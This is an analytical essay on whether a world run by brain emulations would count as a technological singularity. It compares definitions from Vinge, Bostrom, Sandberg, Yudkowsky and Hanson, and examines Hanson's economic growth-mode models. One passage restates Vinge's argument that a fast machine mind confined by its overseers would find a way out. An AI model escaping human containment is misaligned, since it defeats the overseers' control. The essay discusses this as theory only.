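# Whether a Future Dominated by Emulated Minds Would Be a Technological Singularity, and How It Differs from Other Paths to One

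## Emulated minds and Vinge's paths to the singularity

Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, is a hypothetical technology in which engineers would scan a particular person's brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. The model would then behave as that person would. A technological singularity is a break in history caused by technology, though writers disagree about what kind of break counts. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, popularised the idea, as Max More recalled in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. For Vinge, the break would come when technology produced minds greater than human ones. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), described a society run by emulations, which he calls ems.

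Vinge endorsed Hanson's book, writing that there are "different paths to the Technological Singularity" and that Hanson had explored one of them with methods any analyst of future technology could admire. He added that Hanson had cast a bright light on the "foothills of the Unknowable". The book's website identifies the endorser by his prizes and novels, not his name, but a year later, in *The Age of EM* (2017), an issue of Cryonics magazine themed around Hanson, Vinge acknowledged the line about the foothills as his.

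Taken at face value, the endorsement means that a world run by ems would be the same kind of world as one transformed by artificial intelligence, though the two would come about differently. Vinge had been listing routes to a singularity since 1993, so the endorsement can be checked against what he had said before.

### Copying a mind and building one

Making an emulation would take three steps. The first is to scan a brain in enough detail to record the features of individual cells and the connections between them. Early scans might well destroy the tissue. The economist James Miller, writing in the same issue of Cryonics magazine, pictures engineers cutting the brain into thin slices. Hanson thinks the first ems are likely to come from consenting cryonics patients, people whose brains are stored cold in the hope of later revival. The second step is to model how each type of brain cell turns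 the signals it receives into the signals it sends. The third is to run all those models together on a powerful enough computer, connected as the scan recorded.

Engineers would not need to know how a brain thinks in order to emulate it. Similarly, a programmer can run an old video game on a new machine by writing software that imitates the old chip, instruction by instruction, without ever reading the game's code. The engineers would need a good account of single cells, and they would need to be right about how much detail matters. If they left out a chemical process on which memory depends, the emulation would not reproduce the person. Hanson's argument does not depend on whether an em has experiences. He argues that an em would claim to have them as fluently as anyone does, and that the em world would look the same either way.

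De novo AI is artificial intelligence that people design or train from scratch. Today's large language models are an example, because developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing rather than scanning a writer's brain. De novo AI differs from emulation in where the organisation of the mind comes from. An em inherits it whole from one person, along with that person's memories, skills and temperament, and starts out about as able as that person was. The makers of de novo AI have to find a design or training procedure that produces ability in the first place, and the result need not share human psychology or human limits. Developers often understand the finished system rather poorly, so the two paths can't be distinguished by saying that only de novo AI requires understanding.

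The novelist David Brin, also in Cryonics magazine, instead treats emulation as the most direct of six general approaches to artificial intelligence, three of which borrow techniques from nature.

The contrast may also matter for safety. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that evolution has left people with a habit of regarding competition "in a deadly light", and that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with that ancestry. He was writing about humans who enhance themselves with machines, but the same worry applies to ems because they would inherit the same habit.

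### Hanson's scenario

Hanson assumes that emulation becomes cheap before any other technology has automated nearly all human jobs. The scenario only requires ems to come first, so Brin overstates the premise when he describes it as a claim that every other approach to AI will prove fruitless. On the book's jacket, Hanson predicts that ems will "probably" arrive within about a hundred years.

The rest follows because software is easy to copy. In Hanson's example, an employer trains one em to do a job and then copies it a million times. The copies compete for work, and wages fall to roughly what it costs to keep an em running. Ems displace humans in most jobs and soon outnumber them. Most ems descend from the few hundred people whose minds prove most productive under these conditions. Their hardware fills a few very dense cities, where cooling pipes take up much of the volume, while the ems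 work and rest in virtual reality. A typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human. The economy doubles about every month, compared with about every fifteen years today.

All humans retire. They start the period owning most of the capital, so collectively they get rich very quickly. Hanson thinks they may reasonably hope that the ems will leave them in peace, much as workers today let pensioners keep their savings. He expects the age of ems to last a calendar year or two, which is one or two thousand years of experience for a typical em, before some other large change that he does not claim to foresee.

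### Where emulation stood on Vinge's lists

Vinge uses "path" to mean a way of arriving at superhuman intelligence. In a 1998 reply to critics, he reduced his position to two claims. The first, which his lists of paths concern, is that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce such intelligence. The second is that the progress it then made would be harder to understand than past advances.

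Vinge's 1993 essay listed four paths to the singularity. Computers might "wake up" and become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. The connection between a person and a machine might grow so close that the pair counted as superhuman, a route he called intelligence amplification. Biologists might find ways to improve the brain. He returned to the subject in a talk to software engineers, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, and in notes for an AI conference, *The Technological Singularity* (2010). He also wrote a 2008 essay with five scenarios, which Gizmodo listed in *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*.

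| Path | 1993 | 2005 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI in computers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Intelligence amplification | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Computer networks, with or without their users | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Biological improvement of the brain | yes | no | yes | no |
| "Digital Gaia": tiny networked processors throughout the physical world | no | yes | yes | yes |
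| Brain emulation | no | no | no | no |

Vinge revised his list of paths to the singularity over seventeen years but never gave emulation its own entry. In 1998 he explained that he had added distributed processors because their development had impressed him since he wrote the first essay, and by 2010 he thought that biological life, in this context, "doesn't have legs". He came closest to listing emulation in his 2010 notes, where he mentioned "mind uploads" alongside intelligence amplification and virtual reality as the human-centred possibilities on which enthusiasts had concentrated. He called these possibilities interesting but only part of a much broader range.

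Vinge had not necessarily ruled emulation out. An em on fast hardware could count as a computer that has woken up, the first of his paths. Emulation also fits the reason he gave in 1993 for expecting amplification to be easier than pure AI. He argued that in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved", and that building up from ourselves should be simpler than working out what we are and then constructing it. People make a similar case for emulation, though Vinge was arguing for interfaces and networks.

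Vinge also expected digital workers of roughly human ability, but he placed them after the singularity, whereas in Hanson's scenario they bring about the transformation itself. In 1993 Vinge expected a posthuman world to keep plenty of niches for human-equivalent automation. In the 2005 talk he predicted that "plenty of unpleasant jobs" would remain for creatures of about human intelligence, and pointed to his story "The Cookie Monster", in which office staff discover that they are uploaded copies.

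### The 1998 message and its odds

Vinge dealt with uploading most directly in September 1998, in a message that Hanson forwarded to an online discussion list. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, said he did not consider that he had written off the upload scenario that another participant favoured. He said it had the "special virtue" of sidestepping most people's arguments that machine minds are impossible. His reasoning seems to be that someone who doubts engineers could ever design a mind still has to explain why they couldn't copy one. But he objected that the most conservative form of uploading, which changes only the clock speed, gives just "weak superhumanity", his term for a human-quality mind that runs at high speed.

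The same message contains a set of odds, which Vinge offered while calling the exercise "really foolish". He ranked the outcomes from most to least probable and attached no percentages:

1. A very hard takeoff from finely distributed systems. A hard takeoff is a transition that takes days or hours, where a soft one takes years.
2. No singularity, because programmers never get beyond present-day software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
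3. Intelligence amplification, in a tie with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines merging into one larger being, which Vinge expected to be a gentle affair.

Vinge filled fifth place with three dots. Uploading and ordinary AI are both missing from the ranking, although he had noted a few lines earlier that AI carried a high possibility of a hard takeoff, and AI headed his list both before and after this ranking. The omission of uploading is therefore weak evidence that he thought it unlikely. The ranking does show that in 1998 he was thinking mainly about networks and that he put the failure of the whole project second.

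The second-place obstacle, that people cannot design and manage sufficiently complex software, has some bearing on emulation, though Vinge did not draw the connection. It would seriously hinder de novo AI, at least where people have to write the software by hand. Emulation is arguably less exposed, because engineers would only have to copy minds that evolution and upbringing have already shaped. Both paths need a great deal of hardware, so emulation has no similar advantage there. Vinge argued in 2010 that the breadth of projects leading toward a singularity was one of the strongest reasons to expect one. Another path strengthens that argument only to the extent that it could succeed where the others fail, as emulation might if software complexity is the obstacle.

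### How much the endorsement can bear

Vinge added an entry to his lists of paths to the singularity in 2016, when he called the em scenario one of the paths. He wrote only four sentences, in praise of his colleague Hanson's book, and gave no argument for the addition. Such endorsements commit their writers to very little. On the same web page, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could far outstrip human minds, praises Hanson's reasoning from standard economics and then says he would be "shocked to see the future turn out this normal".

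The page Vinge wrote for Cryonics magazine the following year is more informative than the endorsement and somewhat at odds with it. He did not consider a human mind running at high speed to be a superhuman intelligence. He valued ems partly as a novelist, because they let writers "tiptoe up to the edge" of the singularity and still tell stories that present-day readers can follow. This suggests that he chose the word "foothills" with some care and saw the em world as a stage on the way to the singularity. However, he thought the mass copying of particular kinds of mind to suit the market might lead to stranger results than speed alone.

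In the 2005 talk, Vinge advised forecasters to distrust any single grand projection and work out several credible scenarios instead. He described a good scenario as a framework for interpreting events as they happen and for making contingency plans. In 2017 he praised Hanson's book as a model of how to build one, but neither that praise nor the phrase "one such possibility" implies that the scenario is probable.

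The endorsement also does not make clear what the path leads to. The publisher's description of Hanson's book equates the singularity with the arrival of human-level artificial intelligence and presents brain emulation as the most likely route to it. By that definition, the first working em would mark the singularity. Vinge, however, wrote in 1993 that superhumanity was the essence of the singularity, and that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

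## Does an emulation future fit the definitions of a singularity?

The publisher's definition and Vinge's differ on whether an em that runs at ordinary human speed qualifies. Other writers define "singularity" in other ways, and an em world meets some of their definitions but not others.

### Three ideas under one word

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea in writing. Thirteen did, as he recorded in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). One of them was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who complained in *Singularity and Predictability* (1998) that people were using "the singularity" for at least three different things:

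- **Verticality:** a point in time at which technology develops extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that people would be unable to predict what came next, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three claims belonged to the definition. If the first two came true but people could still predict a good deal of what followed, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question", though he thought it worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

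Vinge replied that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and that a prediction horizon was part of what he had wanted the word "singularity" to convey. He expects superhuman intelligence to bring about both.

Ems raise a harder case than the one Bostrom asked about, because Hanson's scenario combines verticality and a good deal of predictability with, at most, a weak form of superintelligence. Bostrom considered a similar case, nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that can assemble almost anything from molecules. He thought that nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring very fast progress by today's standards but not a singularity, because people would still have to design complicated machines. Vinge agreed, and expected progress to level off once the design problems became too complex. Ems would not face this limit in the same way,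 because they can do design work themselves, and an em economy could employ a million copies of a good engineer.

Twelve years later Anders Sandberg (2010), in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature:

- **Accelerating change:** technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- **Self-improving technology:** better technology makes the next technology quicker to develop.
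- **Intelligence explosion:** smarter systems improve themselves, which makes them smarter still.
- **Emergence of superintelligence:** technology produces minds smarter than human ones.
- **Prediction horizon:** rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from what we know now.
- **Phase transition:** the world shifts to new forms of organisation, for example because other minds succeed humanity.
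- **Complexity disaster:** growing interconnection brings higher payoffs and less stability, until a crisis changes how the system works.
- **Inflexion point:** growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow.
- **Infinite progress:** the rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite at a finite date.

Sandberg thought the main groups were accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and he credited Bostrom with noticing them first. He noted that Vinge's 1993 essay uses several of the nine definitions at once.

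### Superhuman intelligence

Whether a fast em counts as a mind greater than a human one depends on a distinction Vinge drew in 1993, while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined at home with limited data access to the outside, and thinking a million times faster than their masters. Given some years of their own time, they would surely find a way out. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for this advantage in speed alone.

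A strongly superhuman mind would be better than a human mind in quality as well as speed. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what such a mind would be like, but he thought the difference was profound. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living," and evidently thought it would not.

A sped-up em is therefore superhuman only in the weak sense. Bostrom took a similar view in a 1998 comment, where he wrote that the first superintelligences might be uploads if de novo AI proved very hard to program, but added the word "weak" in brackets. Vinge believed that too much speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, and that the best guesses about a post-singularity world would come from thinking about the strong kind. On that view, Hanson's book is about the wrong sort of mind for predicting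 what that world would be like.

The comparison with the dog is less damaging to ems than it looks, because humans, unlike dogs, write down what they learn. The thousand years in the comparison is roughly the experience a typical em would accumulate during Hanson's age of ems. People today know vastly more than people did a thousand years ago, with much the same brains, whereas each generation of dogs starts more or less where the last one did. Extra speed would therefore help a society of humans far more than it would help a pack of dogs. Vinge could fairly reply that all this knowledge is still of a kind that humans can grasp, while a dog will never follow a proof however long it lives.

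He also wrote that after a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. A typical em, running at a thousand times human speed, would experience a few thousand years in a few calendar years, so it would be getting close to this limit around the time Hanson expects the era to end.

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes a mind that is merely faster, a large system of minds that work together, and a mind that is better in quality. An em society would have both speed and numbers. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on these forms, explains that they differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each does well by itself. They have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. If Bostrom is right, an em society that was only weakly superhuman could eventually become strongly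 superhuman, and the distinction between weak and strong would be about how long that took. This depends on ems being able to work out how to make better minds, which nobody has shown.

Vinge was willing to count groups as superhuman. His list of paths to the singularity includes networks, and in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". By that standard, a firm of a million fast ems has a strong claim to be superhuman. But humanity would also qualify, so the singularity would already have happened. The definition needs to be stricter if it is to refer to a future event.

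De novo AI isn't designed from a human brain, so there is no particular reason for its quality to stop at the human level. But it must exceed that level before it counts as a singularity. Max More, another of the thirteen commentators, thought human-level AI was fairly plausible and superintelligence much more remote. Vinge answered that most people he had met doubted that AI would reach the human level more than they doubted that it would then go on to superintelligence.

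A system can score well on tests without having surpassed human intelligence. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best language models did little better than guessing on hard science questions in early 2023 and have since overtaken experts with doctorates. Thirty years earlier, Vinge wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. In his 2010 notes, he set a much higher bar, describing creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

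### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

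An em does not meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence, which requires a machine to far surpass every human at every intellectual activity. A fast copy of the best chip designer alive works faster than she does but is not far better at designing chips. A team of such copies might one day build an ultraintelligent machine, and Good's argument would apply from then on, so an intelligence explosion could follow from the em scenario without being part of it.

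Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, writes that the intelligence explosion "is not the same thesis as a general economic or technological speedup", although people often call the speedup a singularity. His example of a speedup is a 1998 paper by Hanson, who modelled an economy in which computers running em software can do skilled human work. World output in that model doubles in months. Yudkowsky grants that this is startling. But Hanson did not try to model an agent smarter than any existing human, or ask whether such an agent could invent a smarter one.

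To separate the two ideas, Yudkowsky borrows a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is roughly the number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to by splitting atoms. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies away, and if it is above one, the reaction grows. For minds, *k* stands for the return on using intelligence to produce more intelligence. He describes three cases:

- If *k* is below one, the result is a "fizzle". Each gain in ability costs so much more than the last that self-improvement soon peters out. Engineers could build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and life would carry on much as before.
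- If *k* is slightly above one, the result is "combustion". The whole economy grows faster as machines take on more of its mental work, but no single machine matters very much.
- If *k* is well above one and the returns come quickly, the result is an explosion. A single system improves itself, uses the improvement to find the next one, and pulls far ahead of everybody else.

Yudkowsky places Hanson in the middle case, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed that this was a fair account of his view.

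The speed of the returns matters as much as their size. The physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first man-made chain reaction in Chicago in 1942 with *k* at 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. This was slow enough to control because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers this reaction as a simple process to think about and not as an argument by analogy, but it helps show how the paths could differ. An economy of ems grows largely by making more hardware for more ems to run on, so its returns are delayed until factories produce that hardware, while a de novo AI that rewrites its own software might avoid this delay.

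Neither path guarantees an explosion, since the returns on self-improvement could be poor in either case. Not everyone uses the term as strictly as Yudkowsky does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from AI that can "meaningfully substitute for human research labour", and argues that this would probably drive very rapid technological development. An em of a good researcher could do the same from its first day at work, so if this ability is the trigger, the two paths are roughly equivalent.

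### A jump in the growth rate

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson describes a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by uneven and very rapid change. This definition does not require superhuman minds. In practice, he counts a change as a singularity if growth becomes many times faster than in the previous era and the switch takes much less time than the old economy took to double. Farming and industry meet both criteria. Fire, writing and computers were important but do not qualify, because the economy kept growing at about the same rate.

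An em economy would also meet the definition if Hanson's forecast is right. The economy would double every month instead of every fifteen years, which is about a 180-fold speedup and within the range he gives for the earlier jumps. He says the forecast does not depend on how fast machine intelligence increases, and that it is enough for machines to do most important mental tasks about as well as people do.

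De novo AI could produce the same jump, but only under certain conditions. Hanson points out that increasingly capable machines have replaced and helped workers for centuries without causing such an explosion. A system cleverer than any human might still be too expensive to use widely, or good at too few kinds of work. Sandberg concluded that extremely rapid growth is likely if minds, whether AIs or brain emulations, become fairly cheap to copy. Ems would meet this condition once their hardware was cheap.

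In 2010 Vinge wrote that the singularity would be "qualitatively different" from the Industrial Revolution and the development of agriculture, because afterwards the intelligence of the top players would be beyond us. Hanson puts all three in the same category, and this is probably the clearest disagreement between the two men about what the word covers. Vinge's criterion also counts against calling the arrival of ems a singularity, because the top players in Hanson's world are still human minds, though they have unusual jobs and run on very fast hardware. By that criterion, the arrival of ems looks like a third economic revolution, larger and quicker than the other two but of the same kind.

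Vinge preferred comparisons from biology. He had long thought that the nearest precedent was the rise of humans among the other animals, and by 2010 he was also drawn to the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life appeared about half a billion years ago. An em world fits the Cambrian comparison badly because most of its inhabitants would be copies of a few hundred people, so it would start with less variety of mind than we have now. Vinge wondered whether the first new minds to arrive might prevent other kinds from developing, and ems that had already filled the economy might do that.

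Yet Vinge's own 1993 argument for rapid progress depended largely on speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can try things out in their heads, which for many problems is thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that minds able to do this much faster than humans would bring a change as radical as the one that separates us from other animals. This argument works as well for an em as for a strongly superhuman mind. In the 1998 discussion, Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the processors involved. He asked which measure of progress Vinge had in mind, and said that the argument about timing also needed an account of how steeply progress rises with processor speed.

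Several other meanings on Sandberg's list also concern growth or upheaval:

- Accelerating change and self-improving technology are too easy to satisfy to be much help. Any steady percentage growth is exponential, and engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so the present economy already qualifies.
- A phase transition fits the em scenario very well, because ems would take over most of the world's work. De novo AI would bring one if it did the same.
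- An inflexion point fits Hanson's picture in a limited sense. In each era the growth rate shoots up and then settles, so the thing that levels off is the growth rate, while output goes on doubling.
- A complexity disaster could happen on either path, but neither implies one.

The oldest use of the word in this context is loose. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of a singularity in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. A world in which every human has retired and ems do the work would surely fit von Neumann's description.

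### Unpredictability

Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics. In his 1998 replies he said he had in mind its use in general relativity, in which it describes a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed. In the 2005 talk he said that what lies beyond the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

"Less knowable" is a much weaker claim than the version Bostrom criticized, in which we can predict nothing beyond what follows from physics. He objected that the strong claim would leave us no reason to try to make a singularity go well, since we could not anticipate the effects of our actions. He also offered two counterexamples. If many independent agents were still competing, we should be able to predict some of their behaviour with ordinary economic reasoning. And if people managed to give superintelligent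 machines the values they intended, we could infer a lot from those values about the world the machines would make.

Bostrom's first counterexample applies to ems almost exactly as he stated it, because Hanson's scenario is full of competing agents who are psychologically human. If Hanson's method works even moderately well, the em world fails the strong test. His book does not prove that the em world is predictable, since a detailed prediction can be wrong in every detail. The weaker test is harder to apply, because rapid change and strange institutions might make an em society less knowable than past societies were to the people who lived before them, even with no mind in it greater than ours.

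The case for unpredictability is stronger for de novo AI than for emulations, because de novo AI need not share human psychology, and if it became strongly superhuman we might not be able to follow its reasoning. But this again depends on what people build. A de novo AI of roughly human ability, doing routine work under close supervision, would not make the future much harder to predict.

If a singularity is defined by unpredictability, the arrival of ems fits the definition less well than the change that ends their age, which Hanson does not claim to foresee. This definition needs care, however, because experts are usually poor at long-term forecasting even when no singularity is involved, as Sandberg remarks. If ordinary ignorance of the future were enough, every century would be a singularity for the century before.

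### A quantity that becomes infinite

In mathematics a function can have a singularity where its value goes to infinity. Suppose that some quantity *X*, such as technical knowledge, grows according to the equation

d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ

where *g* is a positive constant and φ says how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. When φ equals one, growth is exponential and *X* doubles at a fixed interval. When φ is greater than one, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With φ equal to two, for example, each doubling takes half as long. If the first took a month, the next would take two weeks or so, then one week, and infinitely many doublings would fit into two months.

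An economy that doubles every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but it would remain finite however long it kept doubling. De novo AI could not make a real quantity infinite either. A modeller might describe self-improving AI with an equation in which φ is greater than one, so that the modelled quantity becomes infinite at a critical date, but the equation would have to stop being accurate before then. Sandberg thinks such equations can still be informative, because the date at which they break down may indicate that growth is about to change in some other way.

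Hardly anyone believes that a technological singularity would involve a literal infinity, and Vinge rejected the idea more than once. He wrote in 1998 that the suggestion of something going infinite was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity", and that he "certainly did not mean" it. He rather liked "the transcendence" as a replacement, apart from its religious associations. Some critics still assume that a technological singularity must be a mathematical one, and Sandberg complains that they then dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible.

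### How the two paths compare, and how much is verbal

| Definition | Em scenario | De novo AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level machine intelligence | Met by the first working em | Met when AI reaches human level |
| Weak superhumanity | Met by fast ems | Met if human-level AI runs much faster than people |
| Strong superhumanity | Not met by ems as Hanson describes them | Depends on whether AI surpasses human quality |
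| Intelligence explosion | Not met by growth alone; depends on whether ems can make better minds | Depends on whether improvements pay for further improvements, and how quickly |
| Jump in the growth rate | Met if Hanson's forecast is right | Depends on whether AI can do most work cheaply |
| Accelerating change or self-improving technology | Met, as it is today | Met, as it is today |
| Phase transition | Met | Depends on how much AI takes over from people |
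| Complexity disaster | Depends on whether the economy becomes unstable | Depends on whether the economy becomes unstable |
| Inflexion point | Met for the growth rate if it settles, not for output | Depends on whether growth later slows |
| Unpredictability, strong form | Not met if Hanson's method works | Depends on whether we can infer anything from the AI's values or from competition |
| Unpredictability, mild form | Depends on how strange em society becomes | Probably met if AI is strongly superhuman |
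| Infinite quantity | Not met | Not met |

Much of the dispute is about what "singularity" means. Even if Vinge and Hanson agreed on every event in the em scenario, from the first scan to the monthly doublings, Hanson could call it a singularity because growth had jumped, and Vinge could decline to because nobody in it was more than a fast human. Vinge more or less accepted this in 1998, when he allowed that people could reasonably use the term in several ways and said that he used it for one form of progress and its consequences. In the message that Hanson forwarded that September, Vinge said that discussions of his idea had usually spread to "things quite different".

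Others have avoided the word. In "Past developments and present capabilities", the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the book is not about the "miscellaneous notions" people gather under it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) began a survey of the intelligence explosion by explaining what they were not claiming, because readers associate "singularity" with several ideas they did not wish to defend.

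Clearer definitions would still leave some disagreement, because some of the questions are empirical: whether ems would soon create minds better than their own, whether self-improvement has good returns, and how far anyone can see past the transition. Using the word "singularity" for all of these makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. Sandberg notes that historical data on growth can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Evidence that the economy has sped up abruptly before is therefore relevant to Hanson's kind of singularity but reveals very little about Vinge's.

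## What economic history suggests about another jump in growth

Hanson got his figure of an economy that doubles every month partly by extending a pattern he found in estimates of world output over the past two million years. He thinks the economy has switched to much faster growth twice already, first with farming and then with industry. If a third switch were about as large as those two, output would double every few weeks or months.

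### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, started from economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of world output. (The figures here come from the May 2000 revision; Hanson last revised the paper that December.) Nobody measured output directly for most of history, so DeLong took existing population estimates and inferred output per person from population growth rates. Hanson kept DeLong's figures from 10,000 BC onward and replaced the earlier ones with newer population estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

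He then fitted two kinds of curve to the series. The first is a sum of exponentials:

*Y*(*t*) = *a*₁2^(*t*/*T*₁) + *a*₂2^(*t*/*T*₂) + …

Each term stands for one growth mode, and *T* is that mode's doubling time. A fast-growing term can start so small that it makes no visible difference for thousands of years, and then overtake all the others. Hanson needed four terms to get a good fit. One of them, which doubles every 58 years and leads from 1730 to 1903, matches no obvious era. He thought it was there only because a plain sum can't switch slowly enough from farming to industry.

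The second curve lets the speed of the switch vary. If *x* is what the old mode contributes and *y* is what the new one contributes, total output is

*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, combination. It reduces to the plain sum when *a* is one. The economy switches between modes abruptly when *a* is large and very gradually when *a* is close to zero. Hanson needed only three modes with this form, and the fit was slightly better.

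| Mode | Doubling time, sum of exponentials | Doubling time, CES combination |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unexplained | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the CES fit, *a* is 2.4 at the start of farming and 0.094 at the start of industry. Hanson explains the difference by saying that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting, whereas farming and industry helped each other grow.

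Robin Hanson used round numbers in his 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. He estimated that output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. He put the two jumps in the growth rate at about 250-fold and 60-fold.

### Extending the pattern

If the next jump also speeds up growth by a factor of between 60 and 250, the economy's doubling time would fall from fifteen years to somewhere between about three weeks and three months. The IEEE Spectrum article, however, gives the new doubling time as "somewhere from a week to a month".

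The likely cause is the 6.3 years in the right-hand column of the table. In the CES fit, the switch to industry isn't over yet. The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the farming and industrial rates, and because *a* is so small, the weights shift very slowly. Hanson estimated that the two weights would become equal in 2020. The economy would then be growing at about half the full industrial rate and doubling every twelve or thirteen years, on its way to doubling every six. He made the same point in his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*.

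| Starting doubling time | Divided by 60 | Divided by 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 3 months | 22 days |
| 6.3 years | 38 days | 9 days |

The second row is close to "a week to a month". Hanson's dates also fit that row. He counted ten doublings so far in the industrial era, compared that with sixteen for the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, and expected the next transition by around 2075. Reaching sixteen would take six more doublings, which at fifteen years each would last until nearly 2100. To fit them in by 2075, the economy would have to double about every eleven years.

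If this is what he did, he mixed two sets of numbers. The 60-fold jump comes from comparing 900 years with 15. If the true industrial figure is 6.3 years, industry was about 144 times faster than farming. Used consistently, the CES fit predicts a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, as the 2000 paper reports, and the fifteen-year figure predicts three weeks to three months.

Hanson preferred the CES fit, but growth since then has been slower than it predicted. On that fit, the doubling time should have fallen from about fourteen years in 2000 to twelve or thirteen in 2020. According to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), world output took nineteen years to double after 2000. The CES form also did worse when Hanson refitted both curves using only the data up to 1900 and projected growth to 2000. The sum of exponentials gave a factor of 35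 and the CES form a factor of 22, while the true factor was 37. So three weeks to three months seems a better reading of his evidence than a week or two.

The sum of exponentials also allows much smaller jumps. If the unexplained 58-year mode was real, the Industrial Revolution happened in two steps, which sped up growth about 15-fold and then 4-fold. Another 15-fold step would give a doubling time of one year, and another 4-fold step would give four years. Either would be extraordinary by present standards but far slower than an economy that doubles monthly.

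Hanson's forecast of the economy's next doubling time has changed with his models. His June 1998 announcement of the paper, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range from one month to four years. The abstract of the final version, from December 2000, says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, has the economy doubling "every month or faster". Hanson also thought that the 2008 article was too bold as printed. He recalled that his last draft said the economy our grandchildren see "may" follow such a break, while the printed version says "I expect" it to.

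The timing is even less certain. The 2000 paper gives dates for the next transition ranging from 1963 to 2162, depending on the curve and on what one counts.

### The odds, and how much warning to expect

The number of doublings in each era can be turned into rough odds. Hanson counts nine for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, which makes 26 doublings and two transitions. Suppose that a transition is equally likely during any doubling, and that we start with no firm view of how likely that is. A standard Bayesian calculation then puts the chance that the present era lasts at least *n* more doublings at

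(26 / (26 + *n*))²

At fifteen years per doubling, the chance of a transition is about 14% within thirty years and 37% within a century, and it reaches 50% after about 160 years. Adding the era of brain growth barely changes these figures, but the assumption about how era lengths vary matters much more. With a Pareto distribution, which allows for an occasional enormously long era, the chance within a century drops to about 13%. Two completed eras are far too few to determine which distribution is right.

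These odds are low enough that anyone who expects a transition within a few decades needs further evidence, such as signs that the right technology is close. But normal-looking growth today is not much evidence against one, because both past transitions took much less time than the old economy took to double. If the next transition is similar, we should expect well under fifteen years of warning, and perhaps less than ten.

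*The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* works through an example in which the transition is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. World output grows by 6% in both 2039 and 2040. Growth picks up in 2041, but by no more than it might in an ordinary good year. Growth is then 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. An economist watching only world output would have about two years between the first clear sign of the transition and the year output grew by 50%.

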